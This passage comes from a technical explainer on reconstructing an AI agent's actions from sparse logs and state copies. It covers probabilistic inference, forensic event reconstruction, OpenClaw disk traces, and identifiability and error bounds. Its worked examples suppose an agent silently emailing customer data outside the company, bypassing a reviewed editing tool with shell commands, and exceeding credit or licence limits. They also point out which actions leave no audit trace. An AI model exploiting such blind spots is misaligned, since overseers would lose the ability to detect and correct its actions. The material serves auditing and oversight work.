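This applies to every s′ that matches the copy taken at time t+1. For every other state, αₜ₊₁ is zero.

The backward number, βₜ(s), is the probability of all the copies after time t, given state s. It is 1 at the last copy, and the algorithm works back from there:

βₜ(s) = Σ over a and s′ of π(a | s) × p(s′ | s, a) × βₜ₊₁(s′)

The sum again includes only states s′ that match the next copy. The probability of each action between t and t+1, given the whole record, combines the two:

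p(a | all copies) = Σ over s and s′ of αₜ(s) × π(a | s) × p(s′ | s, a) × βₜ₊₁(s′) / Z

Z is the sum of the forward numbers at the last copy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the backup job missed a copy, every state counts as a match at that time, and the formulas still work.

In the example, the forward number at 10:10 is 0.6 for a refunded charge and 0.4 for a refundable one. The backward number at 10:10 is 0.5 for a refunded charge, because only a credit could then raise the balance again, and 1 for a refundable charge, because either a refund or a credit could. Multiplying the forward and backward numbers gives a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for a refund as the first action and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 for a credit. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.70, gives 43% for a refund and 57% for a credit. With the third copy included, the most probable first action changes from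 a refund to a credit.

With only two steps, we can check this by listing the sequences.

| First action | Second action | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Refund (rejected) | 0 | 0% |
| Refund | Credit | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 43% |
| Credit | Refund | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 34% |
| Credit | Credit | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 23% |

The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the most probable whole sequence. It uses the same recursion as the forward pass, with the sum replaced by a maximum:

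δₜ₊₁(s′) = max over s and a of δₜ(s) × π(a | s) × p(s′ | s, a)

For each s′, the algorithm stores the earlier state and action that gave the maximum. At the last copy, it picks the state with the highest δ and follows the stored choices back to the start. In the example, the highest value at 10:20 is 0.30, for a refunded charge. Tracing back from that state shows that the most probable sequence is a refund followed by a credit.

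The two algorithms give different first actions, and both are correct. A credit is the more probable first action, at 57%, but that probability is split between two sequences, each less probable than the single sequence that starts with a refund. A credit is also the more probable second action, at 66%, but combining the most probable action at each step would be a mistake, because two credits are the least probable of the three possible sequences.

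An auditor should therefore choose the calculation that fits the question. For a finding about the first ten minutes, they need the 57% from the forward-backward algorithm. To describe the whole session, they can use Viterbi's sequence, but should report that its probability is only 43%. The probability that the agent refunded the charge at some point is 77%.

Both algorithms need little computation because they merge all the action sequences that lead to the same state. With six possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.7 quadrillion sequences. If the only hidden fact is whether a charge is still refundable, a forward pass needs at most 240 products. But the computation grows with the number of possible hidden states, and for an agent working on a large file system, there could be far too many to list. The algorithms also need the policy and the forward probabilities. The auditor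 can estimate the forward probabilities by testing, but estimating the policy requires logged sessions or other evidence of the agent's habits.

### Working backwards from the final state

Digital forensic examiners call this kind of inference *event reconstruction*. *SoK* (Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves, 2025) describes it as an attempt to infer past activities by analysing digital artifacts. Pavel Gladyshev and Ahmed Patel proposed a formal version in 2004, which *Analysis of Evidence using Formal Event Reconstruction* (James, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2013) restates and extends.

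Gladyshev and Patel treat the system as a *finite-state machine*, with a finite set of states, a finite set of events and a function δ that gives the next state for every state and event. This δ, which is unrelated to Viterbi's, is a forward model without randomness. The investigator starts from the state in which the system was found, lists every earlier state and event that could have led to it, and repeats this for each earlier state. Witness observations rule out some of the paths, and those that remain are the possible histories.

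#### The printer case

The standard example is a dispute at an invented company, ACME Manufacturing. Alice and Bob share the cost of a network printer. Alice says she has never used it, and Bob says he saw her collecting printouts. The printer keeps a directory of jobs and follows these rules:

- It stores a new job in the first free entry of the directory.
- It prints the first active job it finds in the directory.
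- After printing, it marks the entry as deleted but keeps the owner's name.
- It accepts only one job from each user at a time.

The directory was empty when the printer left the factory. The investigator finds two deleted jobs in it, both Bob's, followed by empty entries.

The last event must have been the printer finishing one of Bob's jobs, and that job must have been in the first entry. A job goes in the second entry only while the first holds an active job. If Bob's last job had been in the second entry, the active job in the first would have been Alice's, since Bob can have only one active job at a time. The first entry would then still show Alice's name, unless it held a later job of Bob's, which the printer wouldn't have accepted. So the second entry must already have held an earlier job of his. Continuing backwards in this way gives a shortest history of six events.

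| Event | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | Empty | Empty |
| Alice prints | Alice, active | Empty |
| Bob prints | Alice, active | Bob, active |
| Printer finishes a job | Alice, deleted | Bob, active |
| Printer finishes a job | Alice, deleted | Bob, deleted |
| Bob prints | Bob, active | Bob, deleted |
| Printer finishes a job | Bob, deleted | Bob, deleted |

There are infinitely many longer histories, since Bob could have gone on printing. James and colleagues handle them by representing all possible histories as an automaton, a finite diagram that accepts some sequences of events and rejects others. They also turn each person's statement into an automaton and compute which histories it and the first automaton both accept. Alice's statement allows any event except Alice printing. No history that fits her statement ends with two deleted jobs from Bob, so James and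 colleagues conclude that Alice must be lying.

That conclusion depends on the model being accurate. If the printer had a fault that sometimes let it accept two jobs from one user, Bob could have filled both entries alone. The model also identifies users by the name on the job, so somebody else at Alice's computer could have printed it. Likewise, an auditor who rules out a history for the account agent needs an accurate description of the agent's tools and permissions.

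Mokhov, Paquet and Debbabi (2009), in *Reasoning About a Simulated Printer Case Investigation with Forensic Lucid*, explain that to disprove a claim, an investigator must show that no explanation of the evidence agrees with it. Finding one explanation that agrees shows only that the claim may be true. Bob's statement rules nothing out, so it agrees with any explanation. Gladyshev, in *Probabilistic reasoning for digital forensics*, adds that if no history fits the evidence, the evidence contradicts the model, and the investigator should question the model before drawing conclusions about anyone's claim.

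Gruber, Humml and colleagues (2023) define *sufficient evidence* of an event as states that, if observed, prove it happened, and *necessary evidence* as states whose absence refutes it. A program called a model checker computes both sets for a given system, and they applied it to the printer case. Under the rules above, two deleted jobs of Bob's are sufficient evidence that a job of Alice's once existed. They aren't necessary evidence, because Alice could have printed and left her name in the directory. In the account table, no state is sufficient evidence that an email was sent, because sending one is a silent action.

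#### Why the method is hard to scale

The number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system. Each entry in the printer's directory can be in one of five conditions, so two entries have 25 combinations and five have 3,125. James and colleagues kept their model to 25 states by leaving out the entries that were still empty. If we record only whether each of 1,000 accounts is frozen or active, the number of possible tables has 302 digits. An auditor could model account 4417 alone only if nothing that happens to other accounts affects it. James and colleagues regard large state spaces as the main obstacle to analysing real systems this way.

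Long gaps between observations cause a different problem. If every state in a system can be reached from every other, knowing the first and last states rules out very little. James and colleagues show this with a small machine in which knowing those two states excludes no transitions. Two copies of a table taken a month apart may be just as uninformative.

Writing rules for a system's events can describe it more compactly than listing its states. *From Clues to Causal Chains* (Hornung and Gruber, 2026) does this with automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for a series of actions from a starting point to a goal. Each event has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. In the paper's example, an illegal file has reached a disk through an email attachment, a Tor browser download or a USB stick. A solver looks for a combination of events that accounts for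 all the traces, such as a message in the mailbox or an entry in a log.

An agent's tools would suit this format well because each has defined inputs and effects. For instance, "post credit" requires an existing account and raises its balance. But Hornung and Gruber have modelled only simple examples, and they leave open whether planning offers more insight than existing techniques.

### Learning which traces an action leaves

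When a system is too complicated to describe with rules, an examiner can perform a known action on it and see what changes. *Differential forensic analysis* finds these changes by comparing two copies of the system. Garfinkel, Nelson and Young (2012) set out a single strategy for such comparisons and applied it to evidence including disks, memory, documents and network traffic. The comparisons produce a catalogue of the traces each action leaves, which an examiner can then look for on another machine where the actions are unknown.

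In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) used this method on OpenClaw, the AI assistant whose runtime logs last only 24 hours. OpenClaw connects a language model to messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can run shell commands, control a browser, edit files and schedule tasks. As far as Gruber and Hilgert know, theirs is the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant.

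They began by reading OpenClaw's source code to find out where it was likely to store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux, performed a series of actions, and saved an image of the disk after each one. The actions included installing the assistant, setting it up and giving it various requests. A script compared each image with the next and listed five kinds of change:

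- creation of a file or folder
- deletion
- renaming
- a change to the contents
- a change to a timestamp

Timestamps can help reveal actions that would otherwise go undetected. If a system updates a file's access time whenever a program opens it, reading the file leaves a trace even though its contents stay the same.

An operating system also changes many files by itself, so Gruber and Hilgert filtered out this background activity. They opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had asked the assistant to do. This step is easier in a laboratory, because the experimenter knows which action to look for. An auditor examining a company's server would have to decide what counts as background without knowing what the agent did.

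#### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Nearly all the assistant's own data is in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The traces below are the most relevant to its actions.

| Activity | Trace |
|---|---|
| The agent calls a tool | Transcript entry with the tool's name, arguments and result, and whether it failed |
| The agent or user schedules a task | Task definition, and a log of each run |
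| The agent delegates work to a subagent | Entry in a list of subagents, which may be temporary, and a separate transcript |
| The agent saves something to memory | New text in a dated memory file |
| Somebody changes the settings | Backup copies of the earlier settings |
| The user sends a photo or voice note | Copy in a folder of received files |
| Somebody deletes a session | Transcript renamed with the time of deletion |

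The first row is an action log. Gruber and Hilgert describe session transcripts as the richest single source of evidence in the system and rely on them for most of their account of how to reconstruct actions. The disk images helped show where OpenClaw keeps its records, but the study doesn't test how well an examiner could infer the agent's actions without those records. It also gives no error rate, because the researchers knew which actions they had performed and didn't try to infer them.

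An auditor without transcripts could still use some of the other traces. A new task definition would show that somebody had scheduled a task, and a memory file might record what the agent had been doing. Transcripts can also help recover missing states, because a recorded edit includes the text the agent wrote. They don't cover changes a user made to the same file by hand.

Gruber and Hilgert also compared their findings with published studies of two other systems. The study of Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents, recovered no structured records of tool calls and didn't treat such records as a category of evidence to look for. Gruber and Hilgert note that AutoGen's runtime logging had been deprecated. So an auditor can't assume that another agent will leave transcripts like OpenClaw's.

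#### The limits of the study

Gruber and Hilgert couldn't get OpenClaw to behave identically from one run to the next, even when they held fixed every setting they could control. When they asked it to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. They say this happens because the language model chooses its output partly at random, the text it receives differs slightly between runs, and outside services may return different answers.

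This makes it hard to predict the traces of a *request*, but it is a smaller problem for inferring an *action*. The locations and formats of OpenClaw's files stayed the same across runs, while the content the model wrote and the tools it chose varied. If a new task definition appears on the disk, the auditor can still infer that somebody scheduled a task, but not whether a user requested it or how they phrased the request.

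The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, with a limited set of actions. The researchers didn't examine memory or network traffic, or check how long the traces survive in normal use. They also note that the software was changing quickly, so an auditor would need to confirm that the catalogue still applied to the version under investigation.

### Inferring edits to programs and tables

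Coding agents usually work in a version-control system, which can also serve as a state-only log because it keeps successive versions of a program but not the editing commands used between them. Software engineers have tools for inferring one kind of edit, called a *refactoring*, which reorganises a program without changing what it does. Examples include renaming a function and moving part of it into a new one.

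RefactoringMiner detects refactorings in Java programs by comparing two versions. Such tools first match parts of the old version with parts of the new one, including parts that have moved or changed slightly, and then apply rules to the matches. Suppose the old version of an invoice function contains four lines that calculate tax. In the new version, those lines are in a separate function, which the invoice function calls. This change fits the rule for "extract function", whereas a line-by-line comparison would show only four deletions and several additions.

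Researchers measure such tools by precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of reported refactorings that are real, and *recall* is the share of real refactorings that the tool reports. If a program's history contains 60 refactorings and a tool reports 50, of which 45 are real, its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%. Low precision would matter most to an auditor who wants to say that the agent made a particular edit, and low recall to one who wants to say that it didn't.

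An auditor can forward-test a detected refactoring by applying it to the old version in an editor and comparing the result with the new version. Any remaining difference needs another explanation. If the tax rate changed from 20% to 2% when the lines were moved, the comparison would isolate that change from the harmless reorganisation.

A tool that compares two versions of a program infers the effect of an edit rather than the command that made it. An agent could extract a tax function with a menu command, by rewriting the whole file or by running a script, and the tool would receive the same pair of versions in all three cases.

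#### Finding one rule behind many changed rows

A single command can change thousands of rows in a database, but a list of the changed rows wouldn't show that one command changed them all. An auditor can look for a short rule that reproduces the difference between the old and new copies of a table. They first match the rows by a stable identifier, such as the account number, and find what changed in each. They then look for a condition that separates the changed rows from the others and a calculation that turns the old values into the new ones.

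| Account | Status | Balance before | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | Active | 160.00 | 165.00 |
| 4418 | Frozen | 80.00 | 80.00 |
| 4419 | Active | 42.00 | 47.00 |
| 4420 | Active | 200.00 | 205.00 |

The rule "add 5.00 to every active account" explains all four rows. With so few rows, the match could easily be a coincidence, and "add 5.00 to every account except 4418" fits equally well. If the first rule held for 1,000 accounts without exception, a coincidence would be unlikely. The auditor should test several rules and prefer a short one with few exceptions, because a long enough list of conditions can describe any set of changes.

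A rule is evidence of how somebody selected the rows, but it may not correspond to one command. The account agent has no tool for bulk changes, so it could have followed this rule only by posting a separate credit to each account. A scheduled job in the billing system could have posted all the credits with one command. Before attributing the credits to the agent, the auditor would need to know which programs had permission to make bulk changes.

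### What each method requires

The choice of method will often depend on what the company has kept.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained IDM | Logged sessions from a similar agent | A probability for each action |
| Forward testing | A working copy of the environment and a list of candidates | The candidates that reproduce the recorded state |
| Forward-backward and Viterbi | Forward probabilities and the agent's policy | Probabilities for each step, or the most probable sequence |
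| Finite-state reconstruction | A complete description of states and events | Every history that fits the observations |
| Differential forensic analysis | A catalogue of traces, or a test machine on which to make one | Actions known to leave the traces found |
| Refactoring detection and table rules | Two versions, and rules for matching them | A short description of the edit |

A trained IDM is the fastest to use once it exists, but training it requires labelled sessions. Forward testing can establish which actions are possible without any examples of the agent's behaviour, and needs them only to judge which of several matching actions is more likely. A company that has archived old versions of its software but never logged its agent's actions could therefore still use forward testing.

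A catalogue of traces is less demanding than a working copy because an auditor can reuse a published catalogue. Gruber and Hilgert released theirs in a machine-readable format, along with a program that extracts the traces from an OpenClaw installation. A company's own account table has no published catalogue, so its auditor would have to make one by calling each tool on a test system and recording the changes.

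The methods can also be combined. For account 4417, comparing the 10:00 and 10:10 copies suggests a status change and a credit of 40.00. Forward testing can then confirm that the two calls produce the recorded row in either order. The auditor would have to use the tool versions from the day of the incident, because a later update could have changed what either call does.

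## When do several actions fit the same record?

On account 4417, lifting the freeze and posting the credit give the same row in either order, so more forward testing can't show which came first. This kind of ambiguity doesn't depend on chance. Random outcomes and outside changes raise separate problems, which we can exclude by assuming that every action has one fixed result in a given state and that only the agent changes the record.

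### The condition for identifying an action

Under those assumptions the forward model is an ordinary function f, and s′ = f(s, a). The candidate set of a transition contains every available action that gives the recorded result:

C(s, s′) = {a : f(s, a) = s′}

The record identifies the action only if no other available action leads from s to the same s′. The lifted freeze meets this condition, but a balance that rose by 20.00 does not if the agent could have made either a refund or a credit. If the customer had no charge to refund, a credit would be the only candidate, so the same rise in balance can identify the action on one account and not on another.

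Researchers who train latent action models usually need a stronger condition. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) assumes that different actions have different effects in every state, a property called injectivity. *SCAR* (2026) also assumes that each observation comes from only one state. Its proof recovers the pair of states from the pair of observations, then the action from the pair of states. The account agent doesn't satisfy injectivity, because reading an account and sending an email both leave the table unchanged. But an auditor explaining a single transition needs the condition to hold only for that transition.

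*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (Nam, Jonnalagadda et al., 2026) describes a chain in which an action changes the environment and that change alters what an observer sees. At each step, different causes can lead to the same result. A password hidden behind dots is ambiguous only on the screen, and a record of the form's contents would identify it. But if two commands leave the whole environment in the same state, recording more of that environment won't distinguish them, and only a record of the commands themselves would.

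Nam and colleagues conclude that a model trained on observations alone should aim to describe the effects in a scene rather than recover the true action. They then use a small labelled set, 32 trajectories in their main experiments, to connect effects to actions. An auditor can likewise report the effect when the log doesn't identify the action, such as "The balance rose by 20.00", which is true whichever tool the agent used.

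An auditor can also create ambiguity while processing the copies. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) separates ambiguity already present in observations from information lost in an encoder, the part of a neural network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers. If the encoder gives two visibly different outcomes the same code, a forward model that predicts codes can still have zero error on that pair, because it only has to predict the code they share. Accurate prediction is therefore not evidence that the compressed record still distinguishes the actions. An auditor can lose information in the same way without a neural network, by reducing each copy of the table to a list of accounts whose balance changed. A credit of 5.00 and one of 500.00 then look the same.

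#### Questions that an ambiguous record can settle

Even when many candidates fit the record, an investigator can still answer a question if the answer is the same for all of them. In the printer case that James and colleagues analysed, infinitely many histories fit the evidence, but Alice printed in all of them.

The rise of 40.00 on account 4417 could be one credit of 40.00 or two of 20.00. If the company limits its agent to 30.00 in total per customer per day, both candidates violate the limit, and the auditor can report a violation without knowing which occurred. If the limit is 25.00 per credit, only the single credit of 40.00 violates it, so the record doesn't show whether the agent broke the limit. An auditor saves work by checking each candidate against the limit before trying to rule any out.

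### The rank condition for linear systems

For amounts, as opposed to choices between tools, there is a simple test. Control engineers have long studied how to recover the inputs of a system from its outputs, a problem they call input reconstruction or left inversion, because it helps them to detect faults and cyber-attacks. In the simplest case the system is linear:

s′ = As + Bu

Here s and s′ are lists of recorded numbers, u is a list of unknown inputs, and A and B are known matrices. A describes how the state would change without any input, and B describes how each input affects each recorded number. The auditor can rearrange the equation to Bu = s′ − As and try to solve for u.

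If two different inputs u and v both solve the equation, then B(u − v) = 0. A solution is therefore unique exactly when w = 0 is the only solution of Bw = 0. This holds when B has *full column rank*, meaning that its columns are linearly independent and none is a linear combination of the others.

Suppose the table records only the balance, u₁ is the total refunded between two copies, and u₂ is the total credited. Each raises the balance by its own amount, so A = 1 and B = [1 1]. If the balance rises by 40.00, then u₁ + u₂ = 40.00. The agent may have refunded all of it, credited all of it, or done some of each, for example refunding 15.00 and crediting 25.00. Because the two columns of B are equal, the record determines only the sum.

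If the log also has a column for total refunds to date, a refund raises both the balance and the refund total, while a credit raises only the balance. B then has a second row, [1 0], and full column rank. If the balance rose by 40.00 and the refund total by 15.00, the agent refunded 15.00 and credited 25.00.

A matrix with more columns than rows can't have full column rank, so the record needs at least as many numbers as there are unknown inputs. Breukelman, Shinohara and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Unknown Input Reconstruction for MIMO Systems with Convergence Guarantees*, state the same requirement for records that show only part of the state. That many numbers may still not be enough, because a table column that repeated the balance in dollars would add a row to B but no information.

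#### One action at a time

Knowing that the agent did little between copies of the state can make up for a field missing from the log. In *Invertibility of Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Sparse Inputs*, Poe, Mallada and Vidal (2024) study systems in which at most a fixed number of inputs are non-zero at each step, and give exact conditions for recovering the inputs.

Suppose the agent can also refund a charge to the customer's bank card, which raises the refund total but not the balance. There are then three inputs and only two recorded numbers, so the general test fails. If both numbers rose by 20.00, the agent may have made one refund to the balance, or a credit of 20.00 and a card refund of 20.00. If it took at most one action between the copies, that action must have been the refund to the balance. A limit of one action identifies the action for any amount, because no column of B is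 a multiple of another. With B = [1 1], the columns are identical, so the limit doesn't help.

#### Inputs that show up later

Some inputs reach the record only after a delay. If credits stay pending for one interval before they reach the balance, the first copy after a credit shows nothing and the next one shows it. Sain and Massey introduced the idea of an inverse that works with a delay, according to *Hankel-Matrix Approach to Invertibility of Linear Multivariable Systems*. Kirtikar, Palanthandalam-Madapusi and colleagues (2011) give a test for it in *l-Delay Input and Initial-State Reconstruction for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*. Let Mₗ be the matrix that turns the inputs at steps 0 to l into their contribution to the outputs at those steps, and let m be the number of inputs. The starting state and the outputs up to step l determine the first input exactly when

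rank(Mₗ) − rank(Mₗ₋₁) = m

For l = 0, the condition is that M₀ has rank m. If the whole state is recorded, the test reduces to the rank condition on B. Kirtikar and colleagues also prove that if any delay is long enough to determine the inputs, then a delay no longer than the number of state variables is enough. If the inputs are still ambiguous after that many copies, an auditor can't resolve them by collecting more.

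The test assumes that the auditor knows the starting state. Suppose a monitoring page shows, for each interval, how many more emails the agent sent than in the interval before. If uₖ is the number of emails sent in interval k and yₖ is the number on the page, then yₖ = uₖ − uₖ₋₁, and the auditor can recover each count by adding yₖ to the previous count. But if the agent sent 12 emails in the interval before the record begins and the auditor assumes 10, every later count will be too low by 2.

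More generally, if the page shows yₖ = uₖ − c·uₖ₋₁, the auditor's error is multiplied by c at each step. With c = 0.5, the error of 2 emails shrinks to about 0.06 after five intervals, while with c = 2 it grows to 64. Engineers call c an *invariant zero* of this system. Breukelman and colleagues show that their estimator converges to the true inputs from any starting guess if and only if every invariant zero lies inside the unit circle, which here means that c is between −1 and 1. Like an IDM, their estimator needs earlier recordings of inputs and outputs but not the system's equations. Their proofs cover linear systems without noise, and few of an agent's tools meet those conditions.

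#### Sequences of separate actions

Choices between tools have a counterpart in the theory of data compression. *Pebble-Depth* (2020) uses finite-state transducers, which are finite-state machines that write output as they read input. A transducer is *information lossless* if its output and final state together uniquely identify the input. Compression needs this property because otherwise two files could compress to the same result.

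We can treat the agent's actions as the input and the traces in the record as the output. If any action writes nothing and leaves the state unchanged, we can't always recover the input from the output, because a sequence with that action and the same sequence without it give the same output and final state.

### Silent actions

The account agent has two tools like that. It could read the addresses of 1,000 customers and email them to somebody outside the company without changing any copy of the table. Two identical copies show only that the recorded columns matched at those two times, so an auditor who reports "no activity" is claiming more than the evidence supports.

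Failed attempts are silent as well, so the table can't distinguish twenty refused calls from none.

Whether an action shows up in the log depends on the state before the action and on what the log records. Setting a status to "active" changes a frozen account but not one that is already active. Sending an email doesn't change the customer table, but the email does appear in a copy of the mail server's outbox.

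Silent actions fit anywhere, so a candidate set that includes them has no longest sequence. The agent may have read account 4417 once before posting the credit, or forty times. It is more useful to list the shortest sequences that explain the changes, and to list separately the silent actions the agent could have taken. Limits on those actions must come from evidence outside the copies. If the agent had no permission to send email, we can rule that action out. If each call takes at least a second and the agent made its calls one after another, it made at most 600 calls in ten minutes.

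### Different commands with the same effect

A coding agent can often make the same edit with its file-editing tool or with a shell command. If nobody needs to know which it used, the auditor can group the two and report an edit to the file. But suppose the company requires the agent to make all edits with the editing tool, because a person reviews every edit made that way. The group then contains one action that complies and one that doesn't, and the auditor can't tell from the logged copies of the file which one the agent took.

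The same command can also leave the same state when given different arguments. If a folder holds only ".tmp" files, deleting every ".tmp" file in it has the same effect as deleting everything in it. The first is a routine clean-up, but the second may be a dangerous mistake that happened to do no harm. The difference would matter to an auditor deciding whether the agent is safe to keep using.

### What sparse copies lose

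Each copy records the environment's state but not the actions that led to it. Suppose an agent can add or remove one software licence at a time on a customer's account. Two consecutive copies each show five licences, and the auditor knows from a usage meter that the agent made exactly four changes in between. Two must be additions and two removals, so six of the 16 possible sequences fit the record.

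| Order of changes | Licences after each change | Highest number |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 6, 7, 6, 5 | 7 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 6, 5, 6, 5 | 6 |
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | 6, 5, 4, 5 | 6 |
| −1, +1, +1, −1 | 4, 5, 6, 5 | 6 |
| −1, +1, −1, +1 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 5 |
| −1, −1, +1, +1 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |

The auditor can tell how many licences the agent added but not whether the account ever exceeded the contractual limit of six. One more copy, taken after the second change, would show whether it did. If that copy showed seven licences, only the first order would be possible, and the agent would have exceeded the limit. If it showed five, four orders would be possible, all of which stay within the limit. The number of possible orders grows quickly when copies are further apart. Twenty such changes with no net effect have 184,756 possible orders, and without the usage meter the auditor could not rule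 out that the agent made no changes at all.

#### A study of lost edits

Negara, Vakilian and colleagues (2012) measured this kind of loss among human programmers in *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories*. Version-control systems store code only when a programmer commits it, and hours or days of work can pass between commits. The researchers wrote CodingTracker, a plug-in for the Java editor Eclipse. It recorded every edit as it happened, along with test runs, commits and other events, in enough detail to rebuild the code as it stood at any moment.

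Twenty-four people installed the plug-in for their ordinary work. Thirteen were graduate students or undergraduate interns at the University of Illinois, and 11 worked on open-source projects. The plug-in recorded 1,652 hours, an average of about 69 per person, though the hours varied widely. It captured commits for only 15 of them, who made 2,000 between them.

Negara and colleagues counted each addition, deletion or update of a node in the program's syntax tree as one change. A syntax tree represents each part of the code, such as a variable's name or a number, as a node. If the same node changes again before the next commit, the later change *shadows* the earlier one, which never reaches the stored history. If a programmer adds a node and deletes it before committing, every change to that node is lost. In one of their examples, a programmer changes a factor in a calculation from 5 to 4.9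 and then to 4.89. The committed version contains 4.89 and no trace of 4.9.

Of all changes, 37% were shadowed. Only 22% of the shadowed changes came from undoing earlier changes or commenting lines of code out and back in. The researchers call the other 78% authentic, so about 29% of all changes were authentic edits missing from the history.

The surviving changes were often mixed with other edits. Among ten participants who used Eclipse's automatic refactoring commands, 46% of the refactored parts of a program also changed in some other way before the commit. Refactoring detectors have more trouble matching old code to new when someone has both renamed and rewritten a function. Negara and colleagues didn't measure how much accuracy the detectors lose.

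Participants also ran tests in 9,639 logged sessions. A version-control history doesn't record test runs, so an auditor with only the commits couldn't tell whether a coding agent had tested its work.

More frequent copies would recover some of this, but regular spacing may be inefficient. On average, 85% of the changes to a function within an hour fell within 15 minutes, so on a fixed schedule many copies would show no change and a few would each cover a burst of edits. Copying at each save would fit that pattern better.

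The percentages come from volunteers who all used Java and Eclipse, and those who kept the plug-in longer had more influence on the totals. The counting method also recorded moved code as a deletion and an addition, which inflates the number of changes, although the researchers expect this to affect the ratios much less. The share could be higher or lower for an AI agent, depending mainly on how often it commits.

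### Describing the same event at different levels

Some apparent ambiguity comes from the way the auditor describes events. Suppose an agent clicks "Save" in a web browser. The browser sends a request to the server, which runs a database command that changes a row. The click, the request and the command all happened, so an auditor who listed them as competing explanations for the changed row would be dividing the probability among three descriptions of one event.

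The number of candidates also depends on the level at which actions are described. If pressing Enter would have sent the same request as a click, the record leaves two candidates at the level of keys and clicks, but only one at the level of requests. A rule against changing addresses applies to the request, so the auditor can decide whether the agent broke it without knowing whether the agent pressed Enter or clicked.

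The same problem arose in CodingTracker, even though its data was complete. When a programmer renamed a variable from "i1" to "j2", the plug-in recorded four edits, two characters deleted and two typed. Negara and colleagues merged an edit with the previous one if it followed immediately and began where the previous one had stopped, which turned the four edits into a single replacement. They note that such rules sometimes fail, so that one intended change is counted as several. An auditor who has only two versions of the file can report that "i1" became "j2", but not how many keystrokes the rename took.

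The auditor should choose a level of detail that matches the requirement under examination before counting candidate actions. A finer level usually adds candidates that nobody needs to tell apart.

### The smallest achievable error

When several candidates remain and the auditor has to name one, the best choice is the most probable. It is right with probability max p(a | s, s′), so the smallest achievable error, averaged over the transitions that the agent produces, is

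1 − E[max over a of p(a | s, s′)]

where E stands for that average. A larger network or more training data can bring an IDM closer to this figure but never below it, because the limit comes from the record itself. In the earlier refund example, it was 40% without the column for open cases and 16% with it.

If the environment is deterministic, every candidate action leads to the recorded next state with probability 1, so Bayes' rule only rescales the policy's probabilities for these actions, making them add up to 1.

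Suppose an agent read exactly one of eight customer files, each equally likely, and reading leaves no trace in the record. An auditor who names one file has a 1/8 chance of being right, so the lowest achievable error rate is 7/8. If the auditor may name three files, the chance of including the right one rises to 3/8.

#### Fano's inequality

For long sequences, the auditor may know roughly how uncertain the actions are without being able to list every probability. *Fano's inequality* turns that uncertainty into a minimum error. Let ε be the probability of naming the wrong action, M the number of possible actions, and H(a | s, s′) the average entropy of the action once both states are known. Then

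H(a | s, s′) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε.

The proof in *Quantum information theory* splits the uncertainty about the action into two parts. The first is whether the guess is wrong, which accounts for at most h(ε) bits. The second is which action was correct if the guess was wrong. This takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits, because M − 1 actions remain, and it arises only a fraction ε of the time.

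*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a simpler form for M equally likely possibilities. Measured in bits, it is

ε ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Here I is the mutual information between the guess and the true action, which is the number of bits of information the guess gives about the action. For the eight files, the record gives no information about the action, so I = 0, and log₂ 8 = 3. The simple form therefore guarantees an error of at least 2/3, well below the actual 7/8. The bound is loose because it replaces h(ε) with its maximum of one bit and M − 1 with M.

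The full inequality gives the exact answer here, because the entropy is 3 bits and the right-hand side reaches 3 only when ε = 7/8. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states the inequality as a maximum that some distribution attains, so nobody can improve it using only ε and M. The minimum error it implies can still be lower than the actual error. In the refund example with the case column, the remaining entropy of 0.59 bits implies an error of at least 14%, and the actual error is 16%.

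The simple form tells us nothing when there are only two candidates, since log₂ 2 = 1 and the bound is zero or negative. It becomes informative for longer sequences. Suppose a record contains 20 rises in balance, each of them independently a refund with probability 0.6 or a credit with probability 0.4. Each has 0.97 bits of entropy, so the whole sequence has about 19.4 bits, spread over 2²⁰ possibilities. Rearranging the inequality with the same rounding gives ε ≥ (H − 1) / log₂ M, or about 92%. The true error rate is even higher, because the best single guess, 20 refunds, is right for only about one in 27,000 such records.

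### Fields that split a candidate set

An extra field in the copies helps if its value depends on which candidate action the agent took. If the copies include the time when each of the eight customer files was last accessed, the file that the agent read will have a new time, and the error falls from 7/8 to zero.

Weaker fields, such as yes-or-no fields, help less. A yes-or-no field divides each candidate set into at most two parts, so it can at most double the average chance of a correct guess. For the eight files, any such field that splits the set raises that chance from 1/8 to 2/8, whether it separates one file from the other seven or divides them four and four. The even split is more useful if further evidence will follow, because it removes one bit of uncertainty while the uneven split removes 0.54 bits. Three suitable even splits would identify the file.

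If the company knows the probability of each action, it can calculate how much a new field would reduce the auditor's error before adding it. Suppose the agent takes one action per interval on an account with a refundable charge of 20.00. It makes a refund with probability 0.3, posts a credit of 20.00 with probability 0.2, reads the account with probability 0.2, and sends an email, changes the status or changes the address with probability 0.1 each. For each result that the record can distinguish, the auditor names the most probable action behind it. The smallest achievable error is the sum of the probabilities of the actions that the auditor never names.

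| Fields in each copy | Actions that look the same | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|
| Balance, status and address | Refund and credit; read and email | 30% |
| The same, plus time of last read | Refund and credit | 20% |
| The same, plus type of last ledger entry | Read and email | 10% |
| The same, plus both new fields | None | 0% |

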